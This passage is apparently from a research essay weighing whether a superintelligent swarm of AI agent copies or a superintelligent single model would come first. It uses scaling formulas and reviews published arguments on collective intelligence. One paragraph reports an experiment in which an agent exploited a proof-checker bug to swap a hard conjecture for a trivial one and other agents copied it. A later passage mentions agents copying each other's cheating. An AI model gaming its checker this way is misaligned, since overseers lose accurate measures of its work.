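| 0.7 | 292 | 800,000 |

A hundred million copies are enough if λ is above about 0.28. If λ is 0.4, the developer in the example would have enough copies after about four years.

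Running 1 million copies at a hundred times the speed works much better, because the formula has no diminishing returns to speed. At a λ of 0.4, they supply about 400 times the experts' effort. A single copy would be enough if it worked about 620 times as fast as an expert, or about 13,600 times as fast at a λ of 0.7. The required speed is lower when λ is lower because the experts gain less from working in a large group.

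### What the comparison leaves out

The result depends heavily on giving people and copies the same λ. Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, while the experts are well coordinated by definition, so λ could easily be lower for the copies. Better training and tools could also make it higher. The advantage of 100 million copies over 30,000 experts then varies enormously:

| | λ = 0.4 for experts | λ = 0.7 for experts |
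|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 for copies | 26 times | 1.2 times |
| λ = 0.7 for copies | 6,400 times | 292 times |

The calculation also treats each copy as an expert, although an AGI is by definition only about as capable as the median person. If a copy takes ten times as long as an expert to do the work, the 26-fold advantage shrinks to 2.6-fold. If it can't do the work at all, 100 million copies may not be able to either. But Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, and it would have much better tools than people had in 2010.

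The formula also has no equivalent of Trammell's ceiling on the number of copies that can usefully work at once. And some steps take a fixed time. If the experts' ten years include a three-year clinical trial, no swarm can finish in one year. A single superintelligent mind would have to wait for the trial too, so this limit favours neither route.

### What could hold a collective back

Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles to ASI, and these would not affect both routes equally. A developer that ran out of good training data might be unable to train a better model, but could still run more copies of its existing one. A shortage of chips or electricity would directly limit how many copies it could run.

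Larger groups also need more coordination and bureaucracy, which Genewein and colleagues say could quickly lead to diminishing returns. Human organisations partly make up for this because their members specialise. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. But the specialists in a present-day swarm are often the same model with different prompts, so the swarm gains mainly from working in parallel. They say it is an open question how much identical models can gain from being in a group at all.

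Another obstacle is that large groups can find and exploit flaws in whatever measures their success, so a swarm's results could look superhuman when they are not. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents proved mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats.

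A collective could also pass the bar without anyone being sure that it had, because nobody can hire 30,000 experts to work for ten years as a comparison.

Governments could also decide which comes first. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and that large swarms should be illegal. Such a law would make a superintelligent collective harder to build but still let developers train a better individual model.

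### Is intelligence always social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) doubt that a lone superintelligent mind will ever emerge. They expect the next great increase in intelligence to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

Their argument is partly historical. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on knowledge from earlier generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member could do or even understand. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy.

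The analogy is weakened by the fact that developers can change an AI's design much faster than human brains evolve. People could become more capable quickly only by organising themselves better. Genewein and colleagues, who draw a similar comparison with human evolution, conclude that improvements to the individual could matter far more for AI than they have for people since our species appeared.

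Evans and colleagues also have experimental evidence. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate while they think, in which claims made from one point of view are questioned and checked from another. Strengthening this behaviour improved the models' reasoning. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the behaviour more common.

This suggests that debate helps reasoning, but is weak evidence for running more copies. A model that can hold the debate in its own context avoids the lost messages and pressure to conform that cause trouble in groups. Such a model would be both an individual and, in a sense, a society, so the question of which comes first is less clear.

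Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, lawyers and jury have clear roles, whoever fills them. Researchers have studied hierarchy, team size and division of labour in human groups for a century, but have applied almost none of this work to AI reasoning. Applying it might make groups of agents much better.

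The network scientist Petter Holme is more sceptical. In a reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he argues that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. His examples are the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns to academic research. He suggests that collective intelligence outweighed collective stupidity in past generations, but that the two may now cancel out. If so, AI agents that learned from human knowledge would get stuck where people are. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He admits that he too argues from analogies with human society, and would rather people stopped doing so and tried to find out.

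Experiments with AI have found both forces. As an example of collective stupidity, *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that blending several models' answers preserved only about a quarter of the good ideas from a single model. Agents have also copied each other's cheating and talked each other out of right answers. But larger groups did better at rebuilding software from its documentation. The forces cancel, as in Holme's stalemate, only if extra members add nothing, which has happened on some tasks but not on others. Diminishing returns are not enough, because even at a λ of 0.4, ten times as many researchers supply 2.5 times the effective effort.

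### Naam's case against large swarms

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that large swarms of AI agents add speed but much less ability. He argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

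Naam compares the gains from adding agents in experiments with the gains assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. To put the two sets of curves on one scale, he counts each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. The experimental curves are far below the assumed ones at 100 agents, and when he extrapolates them to a billion agents, they are lower by orders of magnitude.

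The gap at a billion agents depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Suppose that one curve rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents, and that another follows N^0.4. On Naam's scale, they give:

| Agents | Equal gain from each tenfold increase | N^0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 9.8 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2,600 |

The largest run that OpenAI has described used about 10,000 agents, so nobody knows which shape, if either, holds for a billion.

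The curves may also describe different things. Experimenters often measure success on harder problems with a test score, which cannot go above 100%, while forecasters use N^λ for the speed of research, which has no such limit. In one experiment where agents rebuilt pandoc, a thousandfold increase in their number raised the score by only 21 points, but the time that groups took to reach a given score implied a λ of about 0.4. Naam accepts that swarms add speed, which is most of what the forecasters' formula requires.

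The philosopher Toby Ord's analysis helps connect the two views by treating a swarm as another way to use more tokens on a problem, as Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. In Ord's example, four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent needed for the same performance. Each therefore used about half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improves performance about as much as giving a single agent three to five times the tokens, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

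Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever a single agent gets ten times as many tokens. With a λ of 0.5, using ten times as many agents would raise the score by only 5 points. Naam could therefore be right that swarms add little to scores, even if the forecasters are right about λ. Clark reports that Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because a value this high suggests that swarms make an intelligence explosion more likely.

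Naam also points to figures from OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This would imply a λ of about 0.1, but the number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and agents may have improved the experiments or done other work. The figures are better evidence of a bottleneck than of what extra agents could do without one.

Naam says that the returns may improve, that there is less experimental evidence than he would like, and that he will have to recalibrate as more comes in. He treats data that Anthropic had newly released as a natural experiment and makes predictions about it. He also leaves room for breakthroughs in how well agents divide up a problem, though he thinks this may depend on the problem's structure. Training might bring such a breakthrough. If trained teams replace prompted ones, as Epoch AI expects,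 later swarms may perform better than today's results suggest.

### Do the successes of swarms refute Naam?

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the best candidate for a counterexample, but without a comparison run with fewer agents, nobody can tell whether the extra agents added ability or only saved time.

A second success came in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. The coordination was impressive, but the result doesn't show that the extra agents could solve a harder problem, because dozens of agents running a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 had already written such a proof in September.

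Both results are compatible with Naam's view, but they don't rule out a superintelligent collective, because Genewein and colleagues include speed in their definition. A swarm that does in one year what a research field would do in ten could meet that definition even if none of its agents could solve a problem too hard for an expert. It would also need to do better work than the field at virtually every kind of task, and Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that adding more agents would be enough.

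### Does the order matter?

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is unsure how much the argument matters while individual models are improving steadily. The strongest swarms run on the strongest models, so a developer benefits from both.

The evidence mostly supports this. When Anthropic gave each agent in a group different facts, groups of Mythos 5 did far better than groups of the other models. Azhar and Warren say they don't know why, so a more capable model may not always make a better team member. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers. A swarm of 100 million agents probably couldn't avoid working as peers, so it may need better individual models as well as more copies.

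The order would also affect how quickly one kind of superintelligence followed the other. A superintelligent individual could become a collective almost at once, because its developer could copy it as soon as chips were available. A superintelligent collective of ordinary models would still have to develop and train a superintelligent individual. A group that outperforms whole research fields should be good at this, but experiments and training runs would take time.

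*Foom & Doom 1* describes the scenario in which a superintelligent individual would most clearly come first, because nobody would need millions of copies. A decade or two ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others imagined that a small team would build a system that improved itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Such a system could appear almost anywhere, whereas 100 million copies would need enormous data centres, which few organisations could build and which would be hard to hide.

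Which comes first would matter most if individual models stopped improving for several years. Developers could then gain much more capability by buying chips to run more copies of the same model. Safety tests on a single copy would keep giving the same results and could miss this change, so testers would also have to examine large groups of copies.

Genewein and colleagues think large enough groups of AGIs would probably be superhuman, at least in how much work they could do. They leave open whether a developer gets more from its chips by running more copies or by making each model larger. As long as developers get more from larger or better models, they have little reason to wait for a collective of ordinary ones.
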